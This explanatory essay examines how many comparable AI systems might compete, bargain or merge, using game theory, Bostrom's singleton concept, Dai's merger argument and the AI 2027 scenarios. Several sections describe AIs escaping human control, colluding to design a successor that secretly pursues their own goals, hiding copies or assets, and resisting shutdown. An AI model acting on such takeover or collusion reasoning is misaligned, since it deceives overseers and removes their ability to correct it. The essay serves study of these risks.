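# Many comparable AI systems instead of one superintelligence: how they might compete, bargain and cooperate

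## What a world of many AI systems means, and the game theory needed to describe it

Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked who would hold power in a world where machines outperform people at nearly everything. Much of the early writing assumed that the first system to reach that level would improve itself, overtake every rival and determine the future alone. But many AI systems of roughly equal power might instead exist side by side, each with its own goals, and the future would then depend on how they deal with one another. The usual tool for thinking about such a world is game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, most of which was developed decades before the AI systems it is now applied to.

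### Singletons, decisive leads and multipolar worlds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the one-ruler outcome a "singleton", which he defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability across most domains, would be a singleton if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would also be a singleton. Bostrom thought even a moral code could be one, if its followers could enforce it widely enough to coordinate the whole world's actions.

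Bostrom's definition of a singleton concerns only the highest level of decision-making and leaves open how things are arranged below it. A singleton may contain many independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, so we can't determine whether one exists by counting AI systems. If thirty AI systems adopted a constitution that they enforced together and that none of them could leave, they would form a singleton under this definition, even though each would still have its own goals. Some disagreements about the future of AI are therefore smaller than they seem, because two writers may be describing the same arrangement when one predicts a single power and the other predicts many powers governed by shared law.

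A system could also take control by force if it had a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world against all opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that such an advantage depends on the holder's circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it. Ten AI systems could each be able to wreck the world while none of them could rule it, and that world would be dangerous without being a singleton.

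A multipolar world has more than one centre of power. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over. *The polarity problem draft*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, similarly distinguishes a unipolar scenario, in which one superintelligence shapes the future, from a multipolar one, in which several shape it by cooperating or fighting. Their "polarity problem" is to work out how likely the unipolar scenario is, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AI with general abilities exists.

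Under these definitions, a world with two AI blocs is multipolar, and so is a world with five hundred independent systems. A multi-agent scenario is the narrower case in which tens or more AI systems of comparable power pursue their own goals and none controls the rest. "Comparable" means close enough in power that no system can safely ignore the others, even if some are stronger.

Forecasting a world of many AI systems also requires knowing how they interact, as Katja Grace points out in *Superintelligence 17*, part of her reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. With a singleton, knowing what the ruler wants and what it can do goes a long way toward predicting the outcome. With thirty systems, knowing this about each one is not enough, and they may produce an outcome that none of them wanted.

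### Two or three players, a few, and many

With two or three AI powers, an analyst can reason about particular rivals. Each power watches the others, has some idea of their aims, and knows that if it makes a large move, they will respond. The Cold War is a familiar example. Even a third power complicates matters, because any two can join against the third.

This direct strategic analysis is still possible with a few powers, say four to ten, but it becomes laborious. Five systems form 10 pairs and 26 possible alliances of two or more members, while thirty form 435 pairs and more than a billion possible alliances. Nobody can work through that many alliances one by one, so theorists who study tens of players or more usually use other methods.

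One of these tools is the theory of markets. When there are many sellers, no single seller moves the price much, so each can take the price as given. The economist then needs to know only how buyers and sellers respond to a price, and at which price the amount offered equals the amount wanted. Another tool, population dynamics, comes from biology. The analyst tracks the share of the population that uses each strategy, rather than following individuals, and assumes that strategies with higher payoffs gain share. For AI systems, this growth can be almost literal, since a successful program is easy to copy.

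Both tools are simple because they leave out threats, bargains and alliances between particular players, but having many players does not by itself eliminate these. If three of thirty systems own most of the computing power, the world may resemble a game with a few players more than one with many.

The point at which "few" becomes "many" depends on the situation. *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, Where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many* (1973), by the economist Reinhard Selten, derives it for one model market. Economists before him had commonly assumed that a small group of sellers would maximise joint profits and that a large group would compete. Selten obtained this pattern as a conclusion. There is no reason to expect the same threshold for AI systems, but the model shows that adding two players can be enough to turn expected cooperation into expected competition. Cooperation among sellers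 often comes at the expense of buyers.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player is anything that chooses as one unit, such as an AI system, a group of copies that act together, or a firm with its AI. A payoff is a number that expresses how much the player values an outcome, and the player's goals need not be selfish. A system that cares only about curing disease has payoffs too, and it can still face a dilemma with a system that cares only about protecting forests.

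The best-known game has two players, A and B, who choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) includes a story about trade that fits these numbers better than the usual one about two prisoners deciding whether to confess. Bill's cap is blue and Rose's is red, but each likes the other's colour better. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If they exchange caps, both have 2, and if they both keep their caps, both have 1. If only Rose hands hers over, Bill has both caps, worth 3, and Rose has nothing. Two AI systems could face the same choice if each held data that were more useful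 to the other.

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in either case, so it is a strictly dominant strategy, meaning one that does better than the alternative whatever the other player does. B can reason in the same way, so both defect and receive 1, although both could have had 2 by cooperating.

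Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. A player who leaves mutual defection drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who leaves it rises from 2 to 3. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who first studied this game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, took it as evidence against the idea that such equilibria are the natural solutions of games, so an equilibrium may not be what happens.

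The argument for defecting does not depend on either player distrusting the other or knowing the other's payoffs. Greater intelligence does not remove the problem either, at least in a single meeting without enforceable promises, because a smarter player also sees that defecting pays more. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI agents, uses the same four payoffs, in which a player who cooperates gives up 1 unit and the other player gains 2. A game in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma.

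### A public goods game with thirty AI systems

The many-player counterpart is the public goods game. Thirty AI systems each hold 1 unit of some resource. Each decides once, simultaneously with the others, whether to keep its unit or put it into a common pool. The pool is then tripled and divided equally among all thirty, including those that put nothing in.

If *k* of the other 29 systems contribute, a system that also contributes receives 3(*k* + 1)/30, or 0.1(*k* + 1). A system that keeps its unit receives 1 + 0.1*k*.

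| Other systems contributing | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 29 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

Each member gets 3 if all contribute and 1 if none does. A lone keeper among 29 contributors gets 3.9. The two payoff columns always differ by 0.9, because a contributor gives up 1 unit and gets 0.1 of a unit back. The other 2.9 units go to the rest of the group. Keeping is therefore strictly dominant, and in the only equilibrium nobody contributes and the group holds 30 units instead of a possible 90.

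The game meets all three conditions that Molander proposed in 1992 for a many-player prisoner's dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them. Everyone's payoff rises with the number of cooperators (here by 0.1 for each one). Defecting is always better for the individual (by 0.9). Every switch from defecting to cooperating raises the group's total (by 2).

Systems can benefit from cooperating even if some others don't contribute. If eleven systems contribute and nineteen do not, the contributors get 1.1 each, slightly more than the 1 they would have if nobody contributed. The other nineteen get 2.1 each. The eleven therefore have a reason to form a group, but each member would get 2.0 if it alone stopped contributing, so each also has a reason to leave.

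With the multiplier fixed at 3, the size of the group determines whether there is a dilemma. In a group of two, a system gets back 1.5 from each unit it contributes, so contributing is dominant and there is no dilemma. With three systems the return is exactly 1. With four it is 0.75, and the dilemma appears. The return falls to 0.1 with thirty systems and 0.01 with three hundred.

This result assumes that the players split the benefit, which is not true of many public goods. For example, one more person breathing clean air leaves no less of it for everyone else. Brennan and Brooks, whose analysis the encyclopedia reports, argue that in realistic cases the incentive to defect does not depend on the number of players. They expect it to grow with the number of cooperators, because each further contribution adds less value while the contributor gives up just as much. If they are right, the incentive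 to defect would be strongest when nearly everyone already cooperates, and adding more AI systems would not by itself increase it.

The same game can illustrate population dynamics, in which the mix of strategies can shift without any individual system changing its own. Suppose there are fifteen contributors, which get 1.5 each, and fifteen keepers, which get 2.5 each. If each strategy spreads in proportion to what it earns, after one step the keepers grow from 50% of the population to 62.5%, and the average payoff falls from 2 to 1.75.

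Researchers now run games of this kind with groups of AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), ten agents play many rounds together, and in each round every agent can contribute up to 20 tokens to a pool that multiplies them by 5. Each contributed token returns 0.5 to its owner and 5 to the group as a whole. Keeping tokens is therefore less tempting than in the thirty-system example, where the owner recovers only a tenth of what it contributes.

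### What the common pool could stand for

Contributing to the pool could represent restraint in an arms race. A system that refrains from building weapons gives up some advantage and makes every other system a little safer. Bostrom lists arms races among the problems that many independent top-level powers may be unable to solve, and notes that they are costly even when no war follows. He also lists a race to colonise space that would use up resources belonging to everyone. The pool game probably understates the danger in both cases. In the game, keeping instead of contributing gains a system the same extra 0.9 however many others contribute. In an arms race, a system may be destroyed if it is the only one unarmed, and may rule the rest if it is the only one armed.

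The pool game can also be read as a model of caring for a shared resource. Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons describes herdsmen who each gain from adding cattle to an open pasture while all of them bear the damage. AI systems might be in a similar position with electricity, radio spectrum or orbits around the Earth. But the pool game fits this case only loosely, because the benefits of restraint go mainly to those who keep using the pasture, and nobody benefits if it goes unused. The total benefit is highest at some moderate level of use, so an agreement would aim for a quota rather than abstention.

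Resistance to an aggressor is different again, because it takes a minimum number of participants. Suppose any sixteen of the thirty systems can contain a system that tries to seize control, fifteen cannot, and every system would prefer to leave the effort to others. The encyclopedia analyses this structure as a voting game. Defecting is no longer dominant, because if exactly fifteen others have joined, another system does best to join, as long as it values containment more than the effort. There are now two kinds of equilibrium, one in which nobody joins and one in which exactly sixteen do. The systems may manage to form the group of sixteen if they can observe one another's preparations, but if they know little about one another's plans, each may conclude that its effort would be useless or unneeded, and then nobody acts.

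### Coordination, division and mixtures

In some problems, the systems have no incentive to cheat one another. Suppose thirty systems each choose between two formats for recording contracts, and each receives 3 if all choose the same format and 0 otherwise. This is a pure coordination game. It is an equilibrium for all of them to use either format, because no system gains by switching alone. They can still fail by guessing differently, but a public announcement of which format to use would be enough to prevent that, since no system would have a reason to ignore it.

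At the other extreme, the systems divide a fixed sum, such as 30 units of energy, so one system can gain only if another gets less. This is pure conflict when there are two systems, but when there are three or more, some can still cooperate against the others. For example, two of three systems can agree to split everything and leave the third with nothing.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) sorts strategic situations along this range, from pure common interest through mixed motives to pure conflict. The great majority of games in a standard catalogue of simple games leave some room for cooperation, but a count of possible games doesn't show how often each type occurs in the world. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) claims that most real interactions have mixed motives. It also notes that the best-known results in multi-agent AI research come from two-player contests in which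 one side's gain is the other's loss, partly because these have a clear winner and are easier to analyse. Playing such contests well is weak evidence that a system would do well where mutual gains are possible.

A real multi-agent scenario would mix all of these. Thirty systems building power stations in orbit, for example, would have to settle on common standards (coordination), avoid crowding the orbits (a social dilemma) and agree on who gets the energy (division). These problems interact, so even if all the systems understand that cooperation would triple the total energy, they may still fail to cooperate because each holds out for a larger share.

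Some players can also cooperate at the expense of others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this collusion and lists it alongside miscoordination and conflict as one of three types of failure. One of its case studies is collusion by pricing algorithms in the German retail petrol market, where drivers pay more when the sellers' software cooperates more closely.

Writers hold three main views. The first is that a single system or a merged bloc would end up in control; Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. The second is that many systems would persist and hold one another in check. The third is that many would persist, but competition among them would leave everyone worse off. These views differ partly on whether the first very capable system could disable its rivals before they were able to defend themselves. If it could not, the outcome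 would depend on how many separate players there were and whether they could make and keep agreements. The behaviour of today's AI agents in groups offers some early evidence on that. Another question is whether people would keep a share of whatever the AI systems divide. They might not, even if the systems cooperate perfectly with one another.

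## The view that one system or one merged bloc would end up in control

A single decision-maker could come to control the world in two ways. One system might get so far ahead that the rest cannot resist it, or several systems might merge because they expect to do better together. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on the long-term future of AI, observes that some writers who expected a single winner gave a reason, usually that the first system would improve itself explosively, while others built the assumption into their scenarios. The two routes need separate arguments, because systems might still merge even if none outruns the rest.

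### A front-runner that stays in front

Bostrom gives the best-known case for a runaway leader in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His argument depends on crossover, the point after which a system contributes more to its own improvement than the rest of the world does. Each improvement then helps the system find the next one. He expects growth to be roughly exponential after crossover, so a lead of a few months could be enough to suppress every competitor. The advantage from a lead depends heavily on how fast capability grows. A three-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable as the second system if capability doubles every year, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month.

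A power with such a lead might not use it. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the world with them. Bostrom thinks an AI might be less restrained, partly because human leaders are averse to risk. Few governments would accept an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, but an AI that cared only about the total resources it could eventually control might take the gamble.

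Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, another part of her reading guide, pointed out a difficulty with the period before crossover, when most of a system's improvement comes from the outside world. This suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast. One participant in the discussion argued that a project need not outproduce the whole world to control it, because overcoming the main armies might be enough. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied with the example of a team with a billion-dollar budget. If the team became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate the team's assets than the team was to steal everyone else's.

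Christiano still agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change would bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without a change that fast, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. So they mostly disagree about how abrupt the change will be.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still expect an abrupt change. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare AI development to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron yields 0.98 new neutrons but explodes if each yields 1.02. They suspect that a similar threshold separates today's AI from systems that can develop their own technologies, much as one separated humans from chimpanzees. They write that a world where rival companies advance in step is "not our best guess, but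 it's possible, for all we know."

Yudkowsky and Soares also mention that AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player at the board game Go without a handicap, and ChatGPT were each almost alone in their class when they appeared. These examples show that one developer can cross an important threshold first, but not that it can remain the only one. They acknowledge that other developers later caught up with ChatGPT. The first system would have to use its lead to gain control before others caught up.

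### From many systems to one

In a later chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also considers how a world that begins with many powerful systems could become a singleton. A second technological leap might cause this. For example, the first powerful digital minds might be computer emulations of human brains, run by many competing owners, and one of those owners might then develop a far more capable artificial design. That owner could gain a decisive strategic advantage even though no one had gained one at the first leap.

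Economies of scale could have the same effect more slowly. Large human organisations waste effort because their members want different things, and this limits how big they can usefully grow. A group of AI copies with one shared goal would have much less of this problem, so it could grow past the size at which a human firm or state becomes unwieldy. This makes larger blocs more likely, but more than one could remain, because two large blocs could both benefit from scale.

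The third route is a treaty. Bostrom thinks many independent powers may be unable to solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that a singleton could solve. Those powers would therefore have a reason to create a common authority, if each could trust it. As with a shared constitution, the treaty would produce a singleton only if no member could defy it or leave.

The chance of unification accumulates over time. Suppose that a world of many systems has a 10% chance of unifying in each decade, and that a singleton never breaks up. The chance that one has formed is then 41% after fifty years and 88% after two hundred. These figures hold only if the risk stays constant. If the systems become more secure, so that the 10% chance halves every decade, the chance that they ever unify is about 19%.

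### Dai's argument for merging

Systems of equal power might unify without one making a technological leap or conquering the others. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that several AIs might build one successor to represent their combined goals, or fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition. The computer engineer Wei Dai worked out the economic reasoning years earlier.

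Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because one side knows something the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates agency costs, which arise when the people doing the work have different aims from those they work for. For example, department heads may protect their own budgets, and the merged company must keep supervising them for as long as it exists.

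Merging could take much less effort for two AI systems. They could build a third system that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then give it all their information and assets. If the new system has the agreed goals, nobody needs to supervise it afterwards, so each original system has to check it only once, during construction. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing system is running, since that system might show its rival one program and run another. He wrote that if his analysis was correct, it might be that "any society of AIs will voluntarily merge into a singleton".

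A merger would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The systems bargain over the weight that each one's goals will have.
2. They build the successor together at a site that both can inspect, and each checks that its goals match the agreement.
3. They hand over their computers, factories, weapons and information in stages.
4. They shut down the originals.

The main danger comes during the transfer, before the originals shut down. Whichever system shuts down second could betray the first, but by then the originals should have little left to fight with. A system could also keep secret copies of itself or hide some of its assets.

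A merger replaces the continuing series of bargains that trade requires with one large bargain. This saves more effort when there are more systems. Thirty systems form 435 pairs, any of which might need contracts and ways to enforce them, whereas a single successor can allocate everything itself. It can also move resources to wherever they are most useful without the risk that the recipient will later use them against it. But everything then depends on getting the one bargain and the one successor right.

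Dai considered a second method for minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves. They could stay separate but all adopt the same combined goals, provided that someone, perhaps a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the change. He noticed that this process might stop before it produced a singleton, because once only two blocs are left, there is no third party to supervise them.

### Bargaining over the weights

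Even if a merger agreement is easy to enforce, the systems still have to agree on who gets what. Suppose systems A and B together hold 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 20 units and give the rest to the winner, and both agree that A would win with a probability of 0.7. A can expect 56 units from war (0.7 × 80) and B can expect 24. If they care only about expected resources, both prefer war less than any merger that devotes between 56 and 76 units to A's goals. They would still have to bargain over the 20 units saved by not fighting, and they could fail to reach an agreement if each insisted on nearly all of them.

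They may not even agree on the odds. If A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 60%, A wants at least 56 units and B wants at least 48. That is 104 units in total, so no division satisfies both. More capable systems might be better at comparing evidence and reaching the same estimate, but A may be relying on a secret weapon that becomes useless once B knows about it. They could design the successor to set the weights itself, after it has inspected both sides and can no longer leak what it finds. Both would then have to trust the successor before they knew what weights it would set.

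A system might also build weapons before the talks to obtain a larger weight. In principle, both sides could predict how this arms race would end, adopt the weights it would have produced and save the resources it would have used. This requires them to foresee a contest between minds as capable as their own, including inventions that neither has made yet.

The weighted average can also fail to divide resources in proportion to the weights. Suppose A and B each gain one point per unit of energy spent on their own projects, and the successor has 100 units to spend and weights A's points at 0.6 and B's at 0.4. Each unit then produces more weighted value when spent on A, so A gets all 100 units and B gets none. With these goals, no choice of weights makes a 60–40 split the uniquely best option.

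The problem disappears if extra energy is worth less to a project that already has a lot. For example, if value rises with the logarithm of the energy spent, a weight of 0.6 gives A exactly 60 units. Otherwise, the systems could hold a lottery that gives A a 60% chance of having its goals adopted, or write the 60–40 split into the successor's instructions.

They also need a common scale for their points. Multiplying all of A's points by 1,000 would not change A's behavior, but it would give A almost complete control of the average. Dai's formula also averages the parents' beliefs, but each parent expects its own beliefs to prove right, so each might prefer a successor that gave more weight to whichever parent turned out to predict events better. These difficulties make a simple average an unlikely design, though they do not rule out other compromises.

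### Obstacles to merging real AI systems

Dai wrote about AI systems with utility functions, which assign a number to every possible outcome. Today's leading systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings adjusted during training. Such a network's goals may be inseparable from its skills and habits, or it may have only a collection of conflicting tendencies.

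Defenders of the argument reply that the systems might not need to write down their goals as a formula if they could find the parts of each network that judge outcomes and combine those judgements. The systems could also negotiate a successor with compromise values, as people draft a constitution. And systems that improve themselves might make their own goals more explicit, because stable goals would be easier to protect and to bargain with. *Paths to singleton*, a framework for how a singleton could arise, goes further. It assumes that any intelligence that does not act as if it had a meaningful utility function is either irrelevant or can be controlled by one that does. This strong assumption removes the objection without answering it.

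Even the constitutional version requires the parents to know how to give a successor particular values. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and an AI that builds a more capable AI faces it as much as people do. Two systems that could not reliably build successors loyal to themselves could not build one loyal to a compromise between them. Until they solved this problem, trade might be safer than merging, even though it takes more effort to maintain, because they could abandon a bad trade but not a bad successor.

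Some critics accept that AI systems will become better at coordinating but expect the improvement to be gradual. Current systems cannot merge, and if their successors learn to cooperate in small steps, power would concentrate gradually and people could notice and respond. People might also hand over control of the world while AI systems were only modestly better than humans at coordinating, in which case perfect coordination would be a later problem. The usual reply is that a gradual process can still end in a merger, so the objection works better against predictions of a sudden merger than against the claim that one will eventually happen.

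Corrigible systems, which allow people to shut them down or change them, pose another obstacle to merging. Suppose a corrigible system and one that resists shutdown want to merge. If their successor accepts shutdown, the resisting system's goals depend on people it does not trust. If the successor resists shutdown, the people responsible for the corrigible system lose control. Two corrigible systems that answer to different people have a milder form of this problem, but their overseers could agree to share control of the successor.

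Corrigible systems could be at a disadvantage if they can't merge. If merging saves a great deal, systems that can merge would outcompete them, and developers would be under pressure to remove whatever prevented merging. The disadvantage depends on how much more merging saves than ordinary contracts do. A corrigible system can still trade, and it may have more support from people than a system that refuses to be switched off.

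### The deal in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, includes a merger of the kind Dai described. In one of its two endings, an American company's system, Agent-5, and a less capable Chinese system, DeepCent-2, have each escaped real human control. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other. Each encourages its own country to build new weapons, and in 2029 the two governments accept a peace plan that the AIs proposed. The two systems jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish but actually pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals. Consensus-1 has no rival once it has replaced them.

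In the scenario, both countries carry out the third step of the procedure above by gradually replacing their old AI with the new one, under monitoring. Suppose each has 100 units of computing power and has converted 30 of them when one side breaks the agreement. The defector controls 70 units and faces its own 30 converted units as well as all 100 on the other side. Hiding a data centre is also risky, because the converted machines in the defector's own country will search for it.

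The same arithmetic works less well between unequal powers. A side that starts with 200 units against 100 remains stronger than the other side and the converted machines combined until both sides have converted a quarter of their machines. But its advantage shrinks throughout the transfer, so if it preferred merging to fighting at the start, it never gets a better moment to attack. This assumes that computing power measures military strength and that the converted machines enforce the agreement.

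*AI 2027 response*, a critique of the scenario, argues that the cooperation between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 is implausible because they are so unequal and would struggle to negotiate. Inequality alone need not prevent a deal. In the earlier war example, B accepts a smaller share because it is weaker, and A still gains by avoiding the damage. The greater difficulty is that Agent-5 is improving quickly. If it expects to be able to defeat DeepCent-2 with few losses in a year, it has a reason to wait instead of making a deal now. The arms build-up in the story may weaken that reason by making any war more destructive.

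The critique also questions the assumption that only two systems matter, since other large American companies would probably still be in the race. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores that possibility, starting with three American companies a month apart and a Chinese company more than six months behind. The field then narrows, partly because two of the American companies merge and the US government later transfers most of the third's computing power to the merged company.

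Three AI systems eventually negotiate over the resources of space. Deep-2, the Chinese system, gets 50%, its ally Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3, which represents the United States and its allies, gets 25%. Elara-3 accepts this share even though its side would probably win a war, because it is more averse to death, destruction and the risk of losing everything. A system's share in a merger or treaty may therefore depend on how much it fears conflict as well as on its strength.

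The three systems again create Consensus-1, this time to enforce their agreement while they continue to exist. The result is a singleton with several independent AIs operating under it. The AIs estimate that making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 will take nearly a year. To enforce the agreement in the first few months, governments shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. They restore the connections after fitting large data centres with devices that let inspectors confirm that nobody is training new AI there, and the closed data centres gradually reopen. Even after Consensus-1 is running, the systems are not entirely confident that they gave it the right goals.

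The scenario's main writer was surprised that it ended so much like one of the endings of *AI 2027*. He had tried a version without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. He did not know whether the resemblance reflected a real feature of such situations or his own lack of imagination, since he had borrowed the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. Because of this borrowing, the two stories should not count as independent evidence that rival AI systems would create a common ruler.

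## The view that many systems would persist and hold one another in check

Other writers expect many AI systems to continue to coexist. They think the economy would produce many capable systems, and that any system that tried to take over would face the combined strength of the rest. They also expect most systems to do better under common rules than by fighting, which would give the systems a reason to maintain the arrangement.

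### Why there might be many systems

The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed description of such a world in *The Age of Em* (2016). He supposes that engineers learn to emulate human brains on computers, and he calls each emulation an em. An em has the habits and skills of the person it came from, but it typically thinks a thousand times faster, and its owner can copy it. Whenever a job pays more than the hardware costs, someone makes another copy to do it, so wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em.

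In Hanson's account, most wages go to about a thousand clans, each made up of all the copies of one person. Clan members trust one another more than relatives do today, so a clan often acts as a unit in finance and politics. He expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate many cities and firms. Local dictatorships could still arise in this crowded, competitive economy, and he thinks strong rulers would be easier to sustain than they are now, partly because a ruler could run faster than its subjects and fill trusted posts with copies of itself.

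Hanson assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for more than small adjustments, so no em can redesign itself into something far more capable. He also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. Language models have already passed that point, and nobody has emulated a human brain. His reason for ruling out one system pulling far ahead of the rest therefore doesn't apply to language models, though his reasoning about cheap copying still does.

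In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler gives a different reason to doubt that one system would pull far ahead of the rest. He reasons from the fact that people create AI systems through research and development to perform tasks. His talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) adds that research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can automate it piece by piece. Technology would then improve faster and faster, producing a growing range of services, including the development of new services. Together these services could do whatever a general AI could do, although no single one could do everything. Autonomous agents would be one product among many, and progress would not depend on them.

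Customers may want agents anyway, since an agent that earns money with little supervision is valuable to its owner. Drexler's picture also leaves open who owns the services. If one company controlled all of them, they would effectively be a single player, however many there were.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind apply similar reasoning to today's AI agents. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each lack this ability. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could divide up the work, a second could search for news and company filings, a third could extract the figures, and a fourth could run the analysis.

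They also argue that businesses will create demand for many specialists, because the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks and cheaper ones are good enough. When they wrote, most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person more than three hours. Single models now manage much longer tasks, so general ability depends less on combining agents than it did, but cheap specialists can still make economic sense.

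A patchwork might go unnoticed, because tests of individual agents would not reveal what the group could do. It could also form suddenly if someone introduced a better program for assigning tasks. If its agents learned to act as a unit, they would be a single player, perhaps strong enough to threaten everyone outside the patchwork.

### A coalition against the leader

Defenders of a balance of power expect AI systems to combine against any system that pulls ahead, since a leader that can beat any one rival may still be unable to beat several together. Otherwise a small lead could grow, even among systems that are comparable at first, as it does in strategy games such as *Civilization*, where the largest empire can support the most research and the biggest army. People who play these games against one another recognise the danger and combine against the leader.

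Suppose a leader of strength 3 faces 29 rivals of strength 1. Assume also that the stronger side always wins and that allies can add their strengths. The leader has about 9% of the total strength. It beats two rivals at once, ties with three and loses to four, so a small coalition can stop it. The rivals' position gets worse if the leader attacks them one at a time and adds each victim's strength to its own.

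| Rivals absorbed | Leader's strength | Rivals left | Rivals needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 29 | 4 |
| 6 | 9 | 23 | 10 |
| 12 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| 13 | 16 | 16 | Cannot win |

Rivals that join the leader in return for a share of the gains change the totals in the same way as rivals it conquers. Allies may also fight less effectively than a single system. If poor coordination wastes half their strength, a coalition needs seven members at the start. The last chance to form one comes after the leader has absorbed seven rivals, when 21 of the remaining 22 must join. If the leader improves itself so quickly that its strength passes 29 before anyone acts, no coalition is large enough.

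To form a coalition in time, the rivals have to detect the leader's plans, which it will try to hide. They must agree that it is the main danger, even if some of them have older quarrels with one another. They must also share the burden of stopping it. Each ally needs some assurance that the others won't make a separate deal with the leader, or become the next threat after they win.

Several coalitions against Napoleon collapsed as he defeated their members or bargained with them separately. Austria made peace with France in 1797, 1801, 1805 and 1809. In 1813, Russia, Prussia and Austria fought him together. In March 1814 they and Britain agreed not to make peace separately, and he abdicated the next month. In ancient China, by contrast, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BC. Earlier alliances against it had fallen apart, and Qi, the last of the six to fall,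 stood aside while Qin destroyed the others.

AI systems could communicate almost instantly, which would remove one obstacle that slowed historical alliances. Each system would still have an incentive to let others do the fighting. Even if thirty systems kept one another in check, they might not all stay independent, because long games of this kind often settle into two evenly matched alliances.

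### Shared law as protection for the weak

A coalition has little military reason to protect a member that adds almost nothing to its strength. Hanson's answer is that shared law could protect such a member. In 2009 he argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that people should care less about whether future robots share their values than about whether humans and robots live under a mutually acceptable law. He compared this to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property, whatever else those neighbours want.

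His follow-up on Overcoming Bias, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, recommends that people and robots use the same institutions to settle disputes within each group and between the two. If AI systems rely on the same courts and contracts that protect people, they can't easily remove that protection without putting their own at risk. He also recommends that the two groups live and work together, so that many alliances include members of both. A sharp division would make it easier for one group to unite against the other.

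Whether the strong would respect the law depends on what they expect to happen after they break it. Suppose thirty equal systems each own 1 unit, and any majority can take everything from the minority. Sixteen systems rob the other fourteen, then nine of the sixteen rob the remaining seven, and after five rounds only two systems have anything left. If each round destroys a fifth of all wealth, those two share 9.8 units. A member of the original sixteen that can't predict which two will be left therefore expects about 0.6 units, less than it started with. But if the sixteen can stop after the first round, each ends up with 1.5 units and is better off for having broken the law.

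The writer Guive Assadi defends a version of Hanson's argument in Daniel Filan's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He imagines three grades of AI, all more capable than people. He argues that the weakest grade would oppose taking people's property because it expects newer systems to make it obsolete too. Filan objects that AI systems could distinguish between those that still do useful work and those that do not. Assadi replies that today's useful systems will eventually stop being useful. His reply works only if these systems expect to become obsolete, and Filan thinks it may be much easier to upgrade an AI than a person.

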